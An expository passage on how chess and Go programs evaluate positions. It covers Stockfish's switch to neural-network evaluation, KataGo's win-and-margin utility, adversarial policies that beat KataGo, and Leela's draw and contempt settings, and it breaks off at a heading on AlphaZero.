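Beal and Smith compared evaluations that contained no chess knowledge, whereas the developers of Stockfish replaced a very good evaluation with a better one. In August 2020 they added a small neural network that could score positions in place of the handwritten formula, and in July 2023 they deleted the formula. They kept the rules, the alpha-beta search and the scores for checkmate and draws, although they have continued to refine the search.

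### The replacement, 2020 to 2026

Chess programmers call this kind of network an NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and took it from programs for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Its inputs in 2020 were basic facts such as which piece stands on which square. A typical move changes only a few of these, so the program can adjust the sums it computed for the previous position instead of starting again. The network is still slower than the formula. Stockfish typically examines about half as many positions per second with it, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation.

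For a while users could switch between the two evaluations with a single option, which made a clean comparison possible. Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* reports a match of 60,000 fast games in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is a score of 63%. On the Elo rating scale, a player rated d points higher than the opponent has an expected score of

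$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

so 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 points. In a second match, with 40,000 games, twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 points.

Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out a month later. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put it about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11. Some of that gain came from the developers' tuning of the rest of the program.

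The handwritten formula survived for three more years in a smaller role. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a hybrid from August 2020 that used the network when material was fairly even and the faster formula otherwise. By 2023 the formula scored only positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided. The developers' note on the deletion, which the testing site Next Chess Move reproduces in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, calls it probably the best formula of its kind. But it took up about a quarter of the code and contributed roughly 2 Elo points. (The documentation dates the deletion to August 2023, but Buchwald (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619*, was already tidying up after it on 13 July.)

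The table lists the main releases, with dates from Computer Chess Index (2026) where the project's announcements don't include them. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours swapped.

| Release | Date | Evaluation | Gain the project reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | Network added beside the formula | Won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11 |
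| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | Last release with the formula | Up to 50 Elo over version 15 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | Formula gone, second and smaller network added | Up to 27 Elo over version 16 |
| Stockfish 17 | September 2024 | Networks only | Up to 46 Elo over version 16 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Inputs for threatened pieces added | Up to 46 Elo over version 17 |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | Small network retired, inputs for pairs of pawns added | Up to 44 Elo over version 18 |

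Version 19 is the current release in late 2026. The gains in the table come from better networks, better search and faster code together, so the August 2020 matches remain the best measure of what the evaluation alone contributed at the time of the switch.

### Why no evaluation can outrank a mate

Where Shannon relied on a large weight for the king, Stockfish reserves separate ranges of scores for forced mates, tablebase wins and ordinary evaluations. In a 2026 copy of the Stockfish source code, a forced mate n plies away scores 32,000 − n, and the program never looks more than 246 plies ahead, so the lowest possible mate score is 31,754. Wins found in a tablebase, a table of solved endgames with few pieces, score just below that. The evaluation function's last step is to limit its result to the remaining range.

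| Score | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 31,754 to 32,000 | A forced mate, higher if it is quicker |
| 31,507 to 31,753 | A forced win according to the tablebases |
| −31,506 to 31,506 | The evaluation |
| 0 | A draw |

Losses mirror wins on the negative side. For scale, the same code values a queen at 2,538.

As in the queen sacrifice example, Stockfish will pass up a forced mate that its search has found only for another forced mate. This holds whether the evaluation comes from the old formula, the network, or a function that returns random numbers, because the program applies the limit after computing the evaluation. Likewise, Stockfish will not allow its opponent a forced mate that it has found if it has also found a way to avoid one.

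This scheme predates the network. A change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200215-1410* (2020) separated mate scores from tablebase scores six months before the developers added the network. The value of mate was still 32,000 in May 2026 (FauziAkram, *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641*, 2026).

Draws have no such protection, since their score, 0, lies in the middle of the evaluation's range. Suppose Stockfish can either repeat the position and draw or play on into a position that the search cannot resolve. If the old formula scores that position −40 and the network scores it +40, the first version takes the draw and the second plays on, although both searches find the draw. The choice of move therefore depends on what an evaluation counts as zero, as well as on how it ranks unfinished positions.

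The guarantee also covers only the mates that the search finds, and the evaluation affects which ones those are. Stockfish skips or shortens lines that look poor, partly by comparing their evaluation with the best score found so far. According to the project's FAQ, Stockfish searches about 1.5 moves per ply at a depth of 50, and therefore misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a lower depth. A mate that starts with a queen sacrifice is an obvious candidate. The evaluation can delay the search in finding such a mate, though it can't outweigh the mate once it is found.

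Stockfish scores a win above everything else, but other code has to identify wins correctly, and some mate scores have been wrong. The program stores the scores of positions it has searched to save work, but it left out the move count needed for the fifty-move rule. A stored mate could therefore turn out to be a draw. Next Chess Move reproduces a correction that makes the program search again when the draw would come before the mate.

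If the position on the board is itself in the tablebases, Stockfish first selects the moves that preserve the win or the draw and then searches only those, according to the documentation. In such positions the evaluation can influence how the program wins but cannot make it choose a move that gives up the win.

### Handwritten parts that remain

Even after 2023 the number that the search receives isn't purely the network's output. In a copy of the Stockfish evaluation code from 2026, before version 19, the program increases the network's score when there is more material on the board. By that code's piece values, the increase is about a third with all the pieces present and close to nothing with bare kings. The program then reduces the result as the fifty-move draw approaches:

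$$v \leftarrow v\left(1 - \frac{r}{199}\right).$$

Here r is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move. A score of 400 falls to about 300 when r is 50 and to about 200 when r is 100, at which point a player can claim a draw. A side that is ahead can restore its score by making a capture or moving a pawn.

The reduction addresses much the same problem as Samuel's sense of direction. Unlike his preference for quick wins, it reflects a rule of the game, under which a program that shuffles its pieces for too long loses half a point. It therefore adds information about the result that piece placement alone does not supply.

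### What the network learns from

According to the August 2020 announcement, the network learned from "the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth". Each training position therefore came with a score from a search. Presumably the first of those searches used the handwritten formula at their leaves, because Stockfish had no other evaluation. If so, the network learned to predict, without searching, the score that a search using the formula would return. Stockfish then played better with the network than with the formula in an equally good search. Samuel's learning rule also relied on training an evaluation to predict the results of a search.

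Programmers usually mix in the result of the game. A post on the chess programming forum TalkChess, *TL;DR*, gives the usual quantity to minimise, which one can write as

$$\bigl(\sigma(v) - t\bigr)^2, \qquad t = \lambda\,\sigma(s) + (1-\lambda)\,z.$$

The network's output is v, the search score is s, and z is the result of the game, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The function σ turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. The programmer chooses λ. If the search score of a position converts to 0.7, the game was drawn, and λ is 0.75, the target is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.65.

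If λ is 1, game results play no direct part in training. The network could then inherit any systematic error in the search scores, such as overvaluing bishops, even if that error had lost many games. If λ is 0, the network learns from results alone, as AlphaZero's did. In *Generating original training data* (2025), the developer of another chess program, Leorik, preferred this method as "purer" than giving positions a somewhat subjective score. The drawback is noise, because one blunder at move 60 changes the label on every earlier position in the game, while a search score is specific to its position.

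Since 2021, most of the training scores have come from outside Stockfish. In June of that year, Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* announced that Stockfish had begun using a network trained on data from Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. McMonigle wrote in *NNUE training set generation* that Leela had supplied the scores for most of the positions used to train Stockfish 14's network. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a strong Leela network.

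Leela's network learns to predict how games end, and Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the network has predicted wins, draws and losses separately since July 2019. Stockfish's network learns from Leela's scores, so its connection to game results is largely indirect. It can also learn Leela's consistent errors, and nothing in this part of the training would remove them.

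Game results have also shaped the networks more directly. Another contributor to McMonigle's thread reported that the two newest networks were earlier ones improved by SPSA, a method that slightly changes many weights at once, tests the altered versions in games, and moves the weights in whichever direction scores better. No one supplies a correct score for any position. A change to a weight is kept if the program gets better results with it, even if the network's predictions become slightly less accurate, so it is hard to say exactly what the network estimates after such tuning.

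### From pawns to chances of winning

Chess programs traditionally display their scores in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage worth one pawn. Stockfish's internal scores used 208 units for a pawn in the endgame, and the program divided by that number for display. After a neural network replaced the handwritten evaluation, this conversion meant little, because nothing in the network's training required an extra pawn to add 208 units.

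VandeVondele (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*, listed the displayed score at which Stockfish had an even chance of beating itself in the project's longer test games:

| Date of version | Score for a 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1.13 pawns |
| June 2021 | 1.15 pawns |
| April 2022 | 1.34 pawns |
| July 2022 | 1.67 pawns |

A user who upgraded from the April version to the July one would have seen displayed advantages grow by about a quarter for the same positions. VandeVondele therefore redefined the display so that +1.00 always means a 50% chance of winning, with most of the remaining games drawn. This became the convention with Stockfish 15.1 in December 2022. In test data from June 2023, VandeVondele (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230622-0817*, found that 99.1% of games with a score of 0.00 at move 32 ended in a draw.

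The internal scores kept drifting, so the developers periodically refitted the conversion. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) records that they raised the divisor from 328 to 345 after the second network arrived, using about 200 million positions from 3.4 million test games. The percentages apply to games between equally strong copies of Stockfish at a particular speed. Against a beginner, Stockfish might still be almost certain to win with a score of −1.00.

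VandeVondele's note ends with "No functional change", which programmers write when a modification does not affect the moves. The new divisor changed the figures on the screen but not the comparisons inside the search, so the program's goal did not change from pawns to winning in December 2022. Even before then, it would have given up any number of pawns for a mate that it had found.

### How changes get in

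Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers to play the new version against the old. They tested changes to the handwritten formula this way for years, and they now test the neural networks that replaced it in the same way. Contributors upload candidate networks, and those with good results become official.

Fishtest decides after each batch of games whether to continue a test. It compares how likely the results would be under two assumptions, for example that the change gains 2 rating points and that it gains none. The test stops when the logarithm of the ratio of these likelihoods reaches 2.94 or −2.94. These limits, ±ln(0.95/0.05), keep the chance of a wrong verdict at about 5% if either assumption is true. Stockfish's *Releases* includes a search change that passed such a test after 26,136 games, with 6,564 wins and 6,305 losses. It then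 had to pass a stricter test, which took 52,968 games.

A change that only simplifies the code gets an easier test, which requires only evidence that the change probably does no appreciable harm. One such change, by peregrineshahin (2022), in *Dev Builds » 20221123-2036*, needed 162,904 games and won 78 more than it lost.

Removing the handwritten formula measurably weakened Stockfish. In three matches of 100,000 games each, the version without it performed between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo points worse, and the margins of error exclude zero. The maintainers removed it anyway because they judged that two points, probably fewer in slower games, did not justify maintaining a quarter of the program. A new evaluation usually has to raise the program's rating, but the developers will sometimes accept a small loss of strength for simpler code.

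*Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (syzygy, 2023) quotes an exchange in which a user called amchess accepted the decision if the only aim was a higher rating, but wanted the formula kept as an option. Elsewhere in the discussion, amchess stressed its value for teaching. A person can inspect a term for king safety in a way that nobody can inspect a weight in the network. syzygy replied that it was a judgement call for the maintainers. The maintainers treated the formula as a means to results and dropped it when it no longer contributed enough to them, while amchess also valued it as a teaching tool.

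### Closed positions: a difference of judgement

Stockfish 12 used both evaluations, and the way it divided positions between them suggests where they differed. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* says that the network took precedence where the formula was known to do worse, typically in balanced, closed positions. In a closed position the pawns block one another and few captures are available, so a plan may take twenty moves to have any effect. The search covers little of this, so the evaluation has to judge whether the plan will work.

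White might have to choose between winning a pawn by letting the position close completely and keeping material level with a file open for the rooks. The formula might score the first option higher because it has a term for the extra pawn. The network might score the closed position near zero if games from similar positions had mostly been drawn. The two versions would then play different moves, and an observer could describe one as greedy for pawns and the other as keen on open lines.

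But if the search could follow both moves to the end of the game, the two versions would give the closed position the same score, 0 if it was a draw, and would also score the alternative the same. Their scores differ because the search stops before the end. A version with a different goal, such as getting itself mated, would still give different scores however far it searched. The difference in closed positions therefore looks like one of judgement.

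The match results support the same conclusion. Both versions in the August 2020 test used the same definition of a win, so the network's large lead is evidence that it evaluated unfinished positions better by that shared standard. The results don't prove that the network's scores reflect only the expected result of the game. The network might, for example, give higher scores to keeping the queens on in positions that are won either way. Fishtest would not penalise this preference unless it led to lost points, and the search would follow it whenever it found no forced mate.

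## Go programs that estimate the chance of winning or the margin

Both of Stockfish's evaluations served to predict the result of a chess game, which can only be a win, a draw or a loss. A game of Go also ends with a margin. Each player scores a point for every place on the board that they occupy or surround, White gets a bonus called komi (typically 7.5 points) for moving second, and the higher total wins. A win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. A Go programmer can therefore choose between two estimands for an evaluation, the chance of winning and the margin.

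### Why AlphaGo gave up points

DeepMind trained AlphaGo's value network only on who won. When AlphaGo was far ahead, many different moves led to an almost certain win, and it often chose one that gave away a point or two. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, point to two such moves late in a published game. Human players estimate the margin as they play, and they judge an endgame move by the points it gains. By that standard these slack moves were mistakes, so an observer who saw AlphaGo's lead shrinking could easily conclude that it played endgames badly. (People have also cited slack moves in arguments about what AlphaZero aims at.)

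Suppose move A wins by 1 point with probability 0.95 and move B wins by 20 points with probability 0.90. Each move loses by 1 point otherwise. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays A, while one that maximises its average margin plays B. The average margin is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9 points for A and 0.90 × 20 − 0.10 × 1 = 17.9 points for B. If the probabilities are right, A wins five more games in every hundred, so choosing it is not a mistake under the rules of Go.

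Many slack moves are harder to justify, because they give up points without making the win any safer. They also leave less room for later errors, so a program with imperfect estimates can lose a game it was winning. Slack can therefore be a weakness even if only winning counts.

### Shifted handicaps and tie-breakers

Go programmers ran into this problem before AlphaGo, in programs that used Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts. Programs that scored each playout by its margin did worse than programs that counted only wins, because an occasional huge win could outweigh many narrow losses. Programmers kept counting wins but looked for ways to discourage slack moves.

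One method was to shift the komi during the search. If the program was winning more than about 60% of its playouts, it gave the opponent imaginary extra points, and if it was winning fewer than about 40%, it gave itself extra points. In the example, giving the opponent 10 extra points turns A's narrow win into a loss. A's score falls to 0 and B's stays at 0.90, so the program switches to B. With this komi, the program is estimating its chance of winning by more than 10 points.

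Another method used the margin as a tie-breaker. A typical version based 90% of a playout's score on the result and 10% on a curve that rose with the margin and then levelled off. This discourages giving up points needlessly, but it doesn't change the choice in the example. As long as the curve treats both players alike, B's larger margin can't make up for its extra losses, however steep the curve is.

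### A program trained on the margin alone

According to folklore among Go programmers, one could not simply train an AlphaGo-like program on the margin. The worry, as Morandin, Amato and colleagues explained in *SAI*, was that the search averages the values of many positions, so a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point. To test the idea on a 9×9 board, Pasqualini and colleagues changed Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor AlphaGo Zero, so that its network predicted the margin and its search maximised it. They still promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the previous one.

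By 1.4 million games of self-play, the program had stopped improving, and its level was modest. It won 48% of its games against a comparable program's network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. It lost 14 of 15 games to one of the researchers, a strong amateur. Several times it had a clear advantage, or a balanced position in which a narrow win was available, and lost by playing for a bigger win.

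One would expect a program to play roughly this way if it valued an extra 19 points more than a few percent of its winning chances. But a program that maximises its average margin should take such risks only when they gain points on average. Pasqualini and colleagues call some of the attempts "self-delusional", which suggests that the program also misjudged its chances. The match doesn't show how many losses came from pursuing the margin and how many from estimating it badly.

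### KataGo's utility

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gives weight to both the result and the margin. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, defines the utility of a game that ends with a margin of x points as

$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board and x<sub>0</sub> is the average margin the network predicts for the current position. The program updates x<sub>0</sub> at the start of each search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent is steepest near x<sub>0</sub> and flattens on both sides, so the program gains most from likely improvements to the expected margin and little from a small chance of a huge win.

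The table applies each method to the example, with b = 19, c = 0.4 and x<sub>0</sub> = 10. The tie-breaker uses the curve 1/(1 + e<sup>−x/10</sup>).

| What the program maximises | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |
| 90% result, 10% margin as tie-breaker | 0.907 | 0.894 | A |
| Chance of winning by more than 10 points | 0 | 0.90 | B |
| KataGo's utility | 0.79 | 0.90 | B |
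| Average margin | 0.9 | 17.9 | B |

With these weights, the margin can outweigh a difference in the chance of winning, so KataGo's utility would favour B even if its chance of winning were only 86%. But a certain win is always worth more than 0.6 and a certain loss less than −0.6, so no number of points can make a known loss preferable to a known win. A 2024 copy of KataGo's example settings splits the weight of 0.4 into 0.1 for a fixed margin term and 0.3 for one with a moving centre.

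Wu added the margin to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. Players credit KataGo with making fewer slack moves than AlphaGo or Leela Zero. Wu's experiments don't isolate the margin's effect on winning, since none of the comparison runs removed it from the utility. One run without the network's training targets for the final margin and the final owner of each point reached a rating of 1,139, compared with 1,329 for the full program. Wu's explanation is that a game's result is a noisy yes-or-no signal, while these targets indicate which part of the board the network misjudged. Learning to predict the margin can therefore help a program estimate its chance of winning, whether or not it also tries to win by more.

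"The margin" can mean the average final margin or the number of points that would make the game even. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu, posting as lightvector, describes a position where one move reliably loses by 4 points and another leads to complications that usually lose by far more but sometimes win. A program that mainly maximises its chance of winning picks the complications and loses by 20 points on average, although 4 extra points would have made the game even. Wu decided to show users the number of points that would make the game even, but kept the average margin in KataGo's utility. He had also noted in the thread that the average varied between training runs because some versions of KataGo played slightly more aggressively than others.

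### A chance of winning for every handicap

SAI, a modified Leela Zero, estimates the chance of winning at every possible komi. In Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), a second paper titled *SAI*, the chance of winning with x bonus points is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m+x)}},$$

where m is the predicted margin, including the real komi, and β measures how settled that margin is. The network learns both from wins and losses alone. To supply the necessary variety, some training games restart from a lopsided position with the komi changed to make it even.

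The formula shows why slack moves are hard to avoid. If β is 0.5 and the program leads by 10 points, its chance of winning is 99.3%. A move that loses 2 points lowers this to 98.2%, a difference that errors in the network could easily hide. If the opponent had 10 bonus points, the same move would lower the chance from 50% to 27%. SAI therefore averages its chance of winning over a range of imaginary bonuses. A setting controls how far the range extends, and at one extreme the program always treats the game as even and tries to gain every point it can. According to Morandin and colleagues, SAI made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero and beat a professional on the 9×9 board.

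### Where the two estimands agree

If both sides play perfectly from a given position, the game ends with a fixed margin, and the player with the positive margin wins. A program that evaluated this margin exactly would therefore never throw away a won game. It would also rank the winning moves by points, whereas a program that evaluated only the result exactly would score them all the same. When the players are imperfect, each move can lead to a range of margins. The average margin and the chance of winning can then rank moves differently, as they do for A and B.

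A Go program that maximizes the margin would rank a certain win by 20 points above a certain win by 1, however far it searched. A program whose payoffs count only wins and losses would rank them equally. So a programmer who adds the margin to the payoffs changes how the program ranks wins and how much risk of losing it will take for a bigger win. The change in Stockfish was different, because the two evaluations would have agreed if the search had reached the end of the game.

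In some endgames, a program can win only by getting the largest possible margin. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used puzzles in which perfect play wins by half a point, so losing even one point loses the game. KataGo played against a program that solves such endgames exactly. In matches from one set of positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time. In a separate puzzle with only one winning move, it never estimated that move's chance of winning at more than 40%, and with longer searches it settled on a losing move. Since the best result and the best margin require the same play here, the natural explanation is that KataGo's estimates were wrong.

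### Programs trained to beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found much worse mistakes. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data. During its search, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, without access to the network's weights.

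The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although human amateurs beat the adversary easily. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. In its games against KataGo, it took a corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

After the researchers blocked this trick, they trained another adversary, which gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It too loses to amateurs, but it beat KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any human. One of the researchers learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost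 never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but a retrained one succeeded again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. One defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. In the table, a visit is one round of the target's tree search. The attackers of the defended programs had all received further training.

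| Target | Visits per move | Ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked well against known attacks and made new ones harder to develop, but did not prevent them. These tests cover networks only up to May 2024. KataGo's training site has since added stronger networks, including a large one in April 2026, and AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has released transformer networks. Since the vision transformer was also beaten, there is little reason to expect that changing the architecture alone will solve the problem.

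### A different aim or a wrong estimate?

KataGo's losses by passing depended on the scoring rules. When humans finish a game, they agree which stones are doomed and remove them before counting, and KataGo would have won by that convention. The matches used rules designed for computers. Under those rules, most doomed stones stay on the board until a player captures them, and KataGo got no points for areas that contained them. One could therefore argue that KataGo was correctly playing to win under human rules.

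Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and had configured it for the computer rules, which were also used in its training. KataGo therefore had the right rules, but its network may not have learned to apply them in these unusual positions. Its training games used many variants of the rules, so the network may have carried over behavior that is safe under other variants. A preference for large margins can't explain the pass either, because KataGo lost both the game and many points by passing.

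The effect of search supports this reading. Without search, KataGo plays the move its policy network recommends and never scores the finished game. If it searches a pass followed by the opponent's pass, it reaches the end of the game and scores it under the configured rules. With only 8 visits per move, KataGo held the same adversary to a 15% win rate, although the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search more fully. A rule against passing too early stopped the attack in all 1,000 games.

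In the ring attack, KataGo loses under human scoring too. Its network typically gives it more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, then switches to predicting a loss, often just one move before the capture. The earlier prediction was wrong. If KataGo had been pursuing something other than a win, the network could have predicted the loss correctly while the program played on towards it. Deeper search and training on similar positions both reduced the losses.

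KataGo's network, however, learns to predict the results of games between copies of KataGo. If neither copy would detect that a ring could be captured, a 99% chance of winning might be accurate for a game between them and still badly wrong against the adversary. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training against a single, identical opponent is part of the cause. If so, the network would be estimating a slightly different quantity from the one that matters in the match, as AlphaGo's network did when it predicted the results of its own policy's games, though KataGo would still rank a win above a loss.

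Tseng and colleagues also found an attack in which KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions then forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Giving away the stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule, so supposing that it was playing a different version of Go doesn't explain the mistake.

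## Chess programs given different values for draws and stalemates

The easiest payoff to change in chess is the one for a draw, since a programmer can replace the usual 0 with any number. An evaluation trained on ordinary games may then no longer match the payoffs. Leela Chess Zero's (Lc0's) developers kept their network and changed only how the search values the network's predictions. DeepMind retrained AlphaZero from scratch for a version of chess in which stalemating the opponent wins.

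### Predicting draws separately

Leela's network originally produced a single expected score, in which a draw counted as half a win, and later predicted wins, draws and losses separately. The Leela Chess Zero project illustrates the benefit of separate predictions with two drawn games from a computer championship, both of which would fit a single score near zero. In one, Stockfish displayed 0.0 from move 22 onwards, while Leela's predicted chance of a draw stayed below 50% until about move 50. In the other, Leela predicted a draw from early on.

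Write W, D and L for the predicted chances of a win, a draw and a loss for White. The search can then score a position as

$$W - L + d\,D,$$

where d is the value of a draw to White. Lc0's *Engine parameters* gives 0 as the setting for ordinary chess and −1 as the setting for Armageddon, a tie-break game in which a draw counts as a loss for White. (White usually gets more time on the clock in return.) The formula also covers finished games, since a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw d. If the predictions are right, a position's score is the average payoff that follows from it.

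Suppose White has two moves:

| | W | D | L | Score, d = 0 | Score, d = −1/3 | Score, d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Move B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.20 |

The program plays move A, which rarely loses, in ordinary chess, but switches to move B in Armageddon, where a draw counts as a loss for it (d = −1). Since the chances of a win, draw and loss add up to 1, the score in Armageddon equals 2W − 1, which depends only on W, the chance of winning. The program's choice changes when d passes −1/3, but the network's output is the same for every value of d.

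A program with only the single score couldn't make this adjustment, because different chances can produce the same score. A score of 0.20 might stand for move A's chances, or for 60% wins, 40% losses and no draws, but in Armageddon the first is worth −0.40 and the second +0.20. For this reason, a contributor to *opposite castling armageddon*, a forum thread about a chess variant proposed by grandmaster Larry Kaufman, doubted that conventional programs could easily adapt to a rule that makes draws losses. They would have to estimate the probability of a draw, which they generally didn't do.

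In *centipawn score taking armageddon into account*, the programmer xr_a_y describes a workaround tried in the chess program Minic. Minic converts its ordinary score into chances of a win, a draw and a loss, using a curve fitted to its own games. It then adds the chance of a draw to Black's chance of winning and converts the result back into a score. The new score is more sensible, but it depends only on the ordinary score and the stage of the game. If two positions are at the same stage, the one with the higher ordinary score also has the higher new score, so Minic would still choose A over B. The conversion could change Minic's choice only when it compared positions at different stages, or an unfinished position with an actual draw.

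### Limits of changing only the draw score

Leela's developers added the draw score in March 2020. Three years later, in the announcement of version 0.30, they reported that it had worked less well than they had hoped. It had little effect on which openings the program chose. In Armageddon games, where a draw counts as a loss for White, White's chances of winning from the normal starting position were too slim between strong programs. If one opening move wins 2% of the time and another 3%, their scores are −0.96 and −0.94, and a small error in the network can reverse the order. Kaufman also concluded that the variant he had proposed did not give White enough of an advantage to make up for losing every draw, at least when computers played it, and he suggested a stronger handicap for Black.

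The draw score also leaves the policy network unchanged. Like AlphaZero, Leela spends its next visit on the move j with the highest value of

$$Q_j + c\,p_j\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_j}.$$

Here Q<sub>j</sub> is the average score found below the move so far, p<sub>j</sub> is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant, 1.75 by default. As in the earlier formula for tree search, n<sub>j</sub> and n count visits. Suppose the policy network gives A 90% and B 10%, because A is better in ordinary chess, and the averages stay at −0.40 and −0.20. A then has more visits than B until the total reaches about 190. If the search stops before then, the program plays A, even though the search scores B higher.

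In a real search the averages change. The policy network also favours ordinary moves in every position further down the tree, and those moves affect the averages. The developers advise users of the new settings to let the program search at least 10,000 positions. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* warns that with fewer, the program may simply choose the policy network's usual lines.

The predictions of wins, draws and losses depend on how the players in the training games behaved, so a longer search cannot fully correct them. According to Haque and colleagues (2021), Leela's developers trained one family of networks by self-play and a stronger family on the records of the self-play games. In ordinary self-play, both sides valued a draw at half a win.

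Suppose many continuations after move A let White repeat the position. In the training games White often accepted the draw. In Armageddon White would decline it, and some of those draws would become wins and others losses. Black would exchange pieces and play for a draw in positions where Black used to play for a win. White's change raises White's chance of winning after A, and Black's change lowers it. If that chance rose overall from 0.30 to 0.45, while White's chance after move B stayed at 0.40, A would be the better move in Armageddon too, and the program would be wrong to switch to B.

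The search partly corrects this. Inside the tree, both sides choose moves by the new payoffs, so White avoids repetitions and Black seeks them. But at each leaf, the network predicts the rest of the game as if both players had returned to the ordinary payoffs.

Networks also differ in the chance of a draw they predict from the starting position, which ranges from 43% to 65% among those the developers list. Suppose W − L is 0.05 for the networks at both extremes. Their scores for the starting position would be identical in ordinary chess, but in Armageddon they would be −0.38 and −0.60 respectively. Each network's prediction might be right for its own training games. A programmer who had only needed the difference between wins and losses would have had no reason to notice that the draw predictions differed.

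The developers also did a test run, T71.5, in which the program played only Armageddon games. This kind of training changes the predictions and the policy as well as the payoff, so the network no longer has to rely on how people or programs play when a draw is worth half a point.

### Contempt: a different opponent, the same payoffs

Version 0.30 of Leela added a setting called contempt, an old term in computer chess for a program's tendency to avoid draws against weaker opponents. The user enters the difference in Elo rating between the players, and the program adjusts W, D and L to match. Another setting specifies the players' assumed accuracy. Neither setting weakens the search, which can still find tactics well beyond the level it is simulating.

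Against a much weaker opponent, the chances of a win, draw and loss might change to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 after A, and to 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15 after B. With d at 0, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.50. The program plays B, as it did in Armageddon, but this time because B should earn more points under the ordinary rules.

The two settings can lead to different moves when the search reaches the end of the game. If White must choose between an immediate draw and being checkmated, a program with contempt alone scores the draw 0 and the mate −1, so it takes the draw however weak the opponent is assumed to be. With the draw score d set to −1, both outcomes score −1 and the program doesn't prefer either. Contempt changes what the evaluation estimates, from the result against an equal to the result against a particular kind of opponent, while the draw score changes the payoff at the end of the game.

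Evidence can also show that a contempt setting is wrong. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler made a video series in which Leela prepared openings for a player rated 2700 facing one rated 2300. The developers later found that their rating model, which suited matches between computers, had exaggerated the difference. The settings had been closer to those for a player rated 2300 facing one rated 1950, with contempt at full strength. They corrected the model in version 0.31. No collection of games could show in the same way that d should be −1, because that depends on the rules of the event.

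Contempt also helps in games where Leela starts with a piece missing. A network that assumes an equal opponent may predict a loss after almost every move, which gives the search little basis for choosing a move. Assuming a weaker opponent restores some predicted chance of winning. The developers suggest an assumed advantage of 250 points when Leela starts without a knight, and report reasonable play even without a rook and a knight. Play was poor without a bishop.

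The settings can be combined. For a game that White must win, the developers recommend a draw score of −1 and the real rating difference, with 30 to 100 points added to that difference in Armageddon to account for White's extra time. They say this makes little sense at the highest level, where White would win too rarely.

### AlphaZero when stalemate wins

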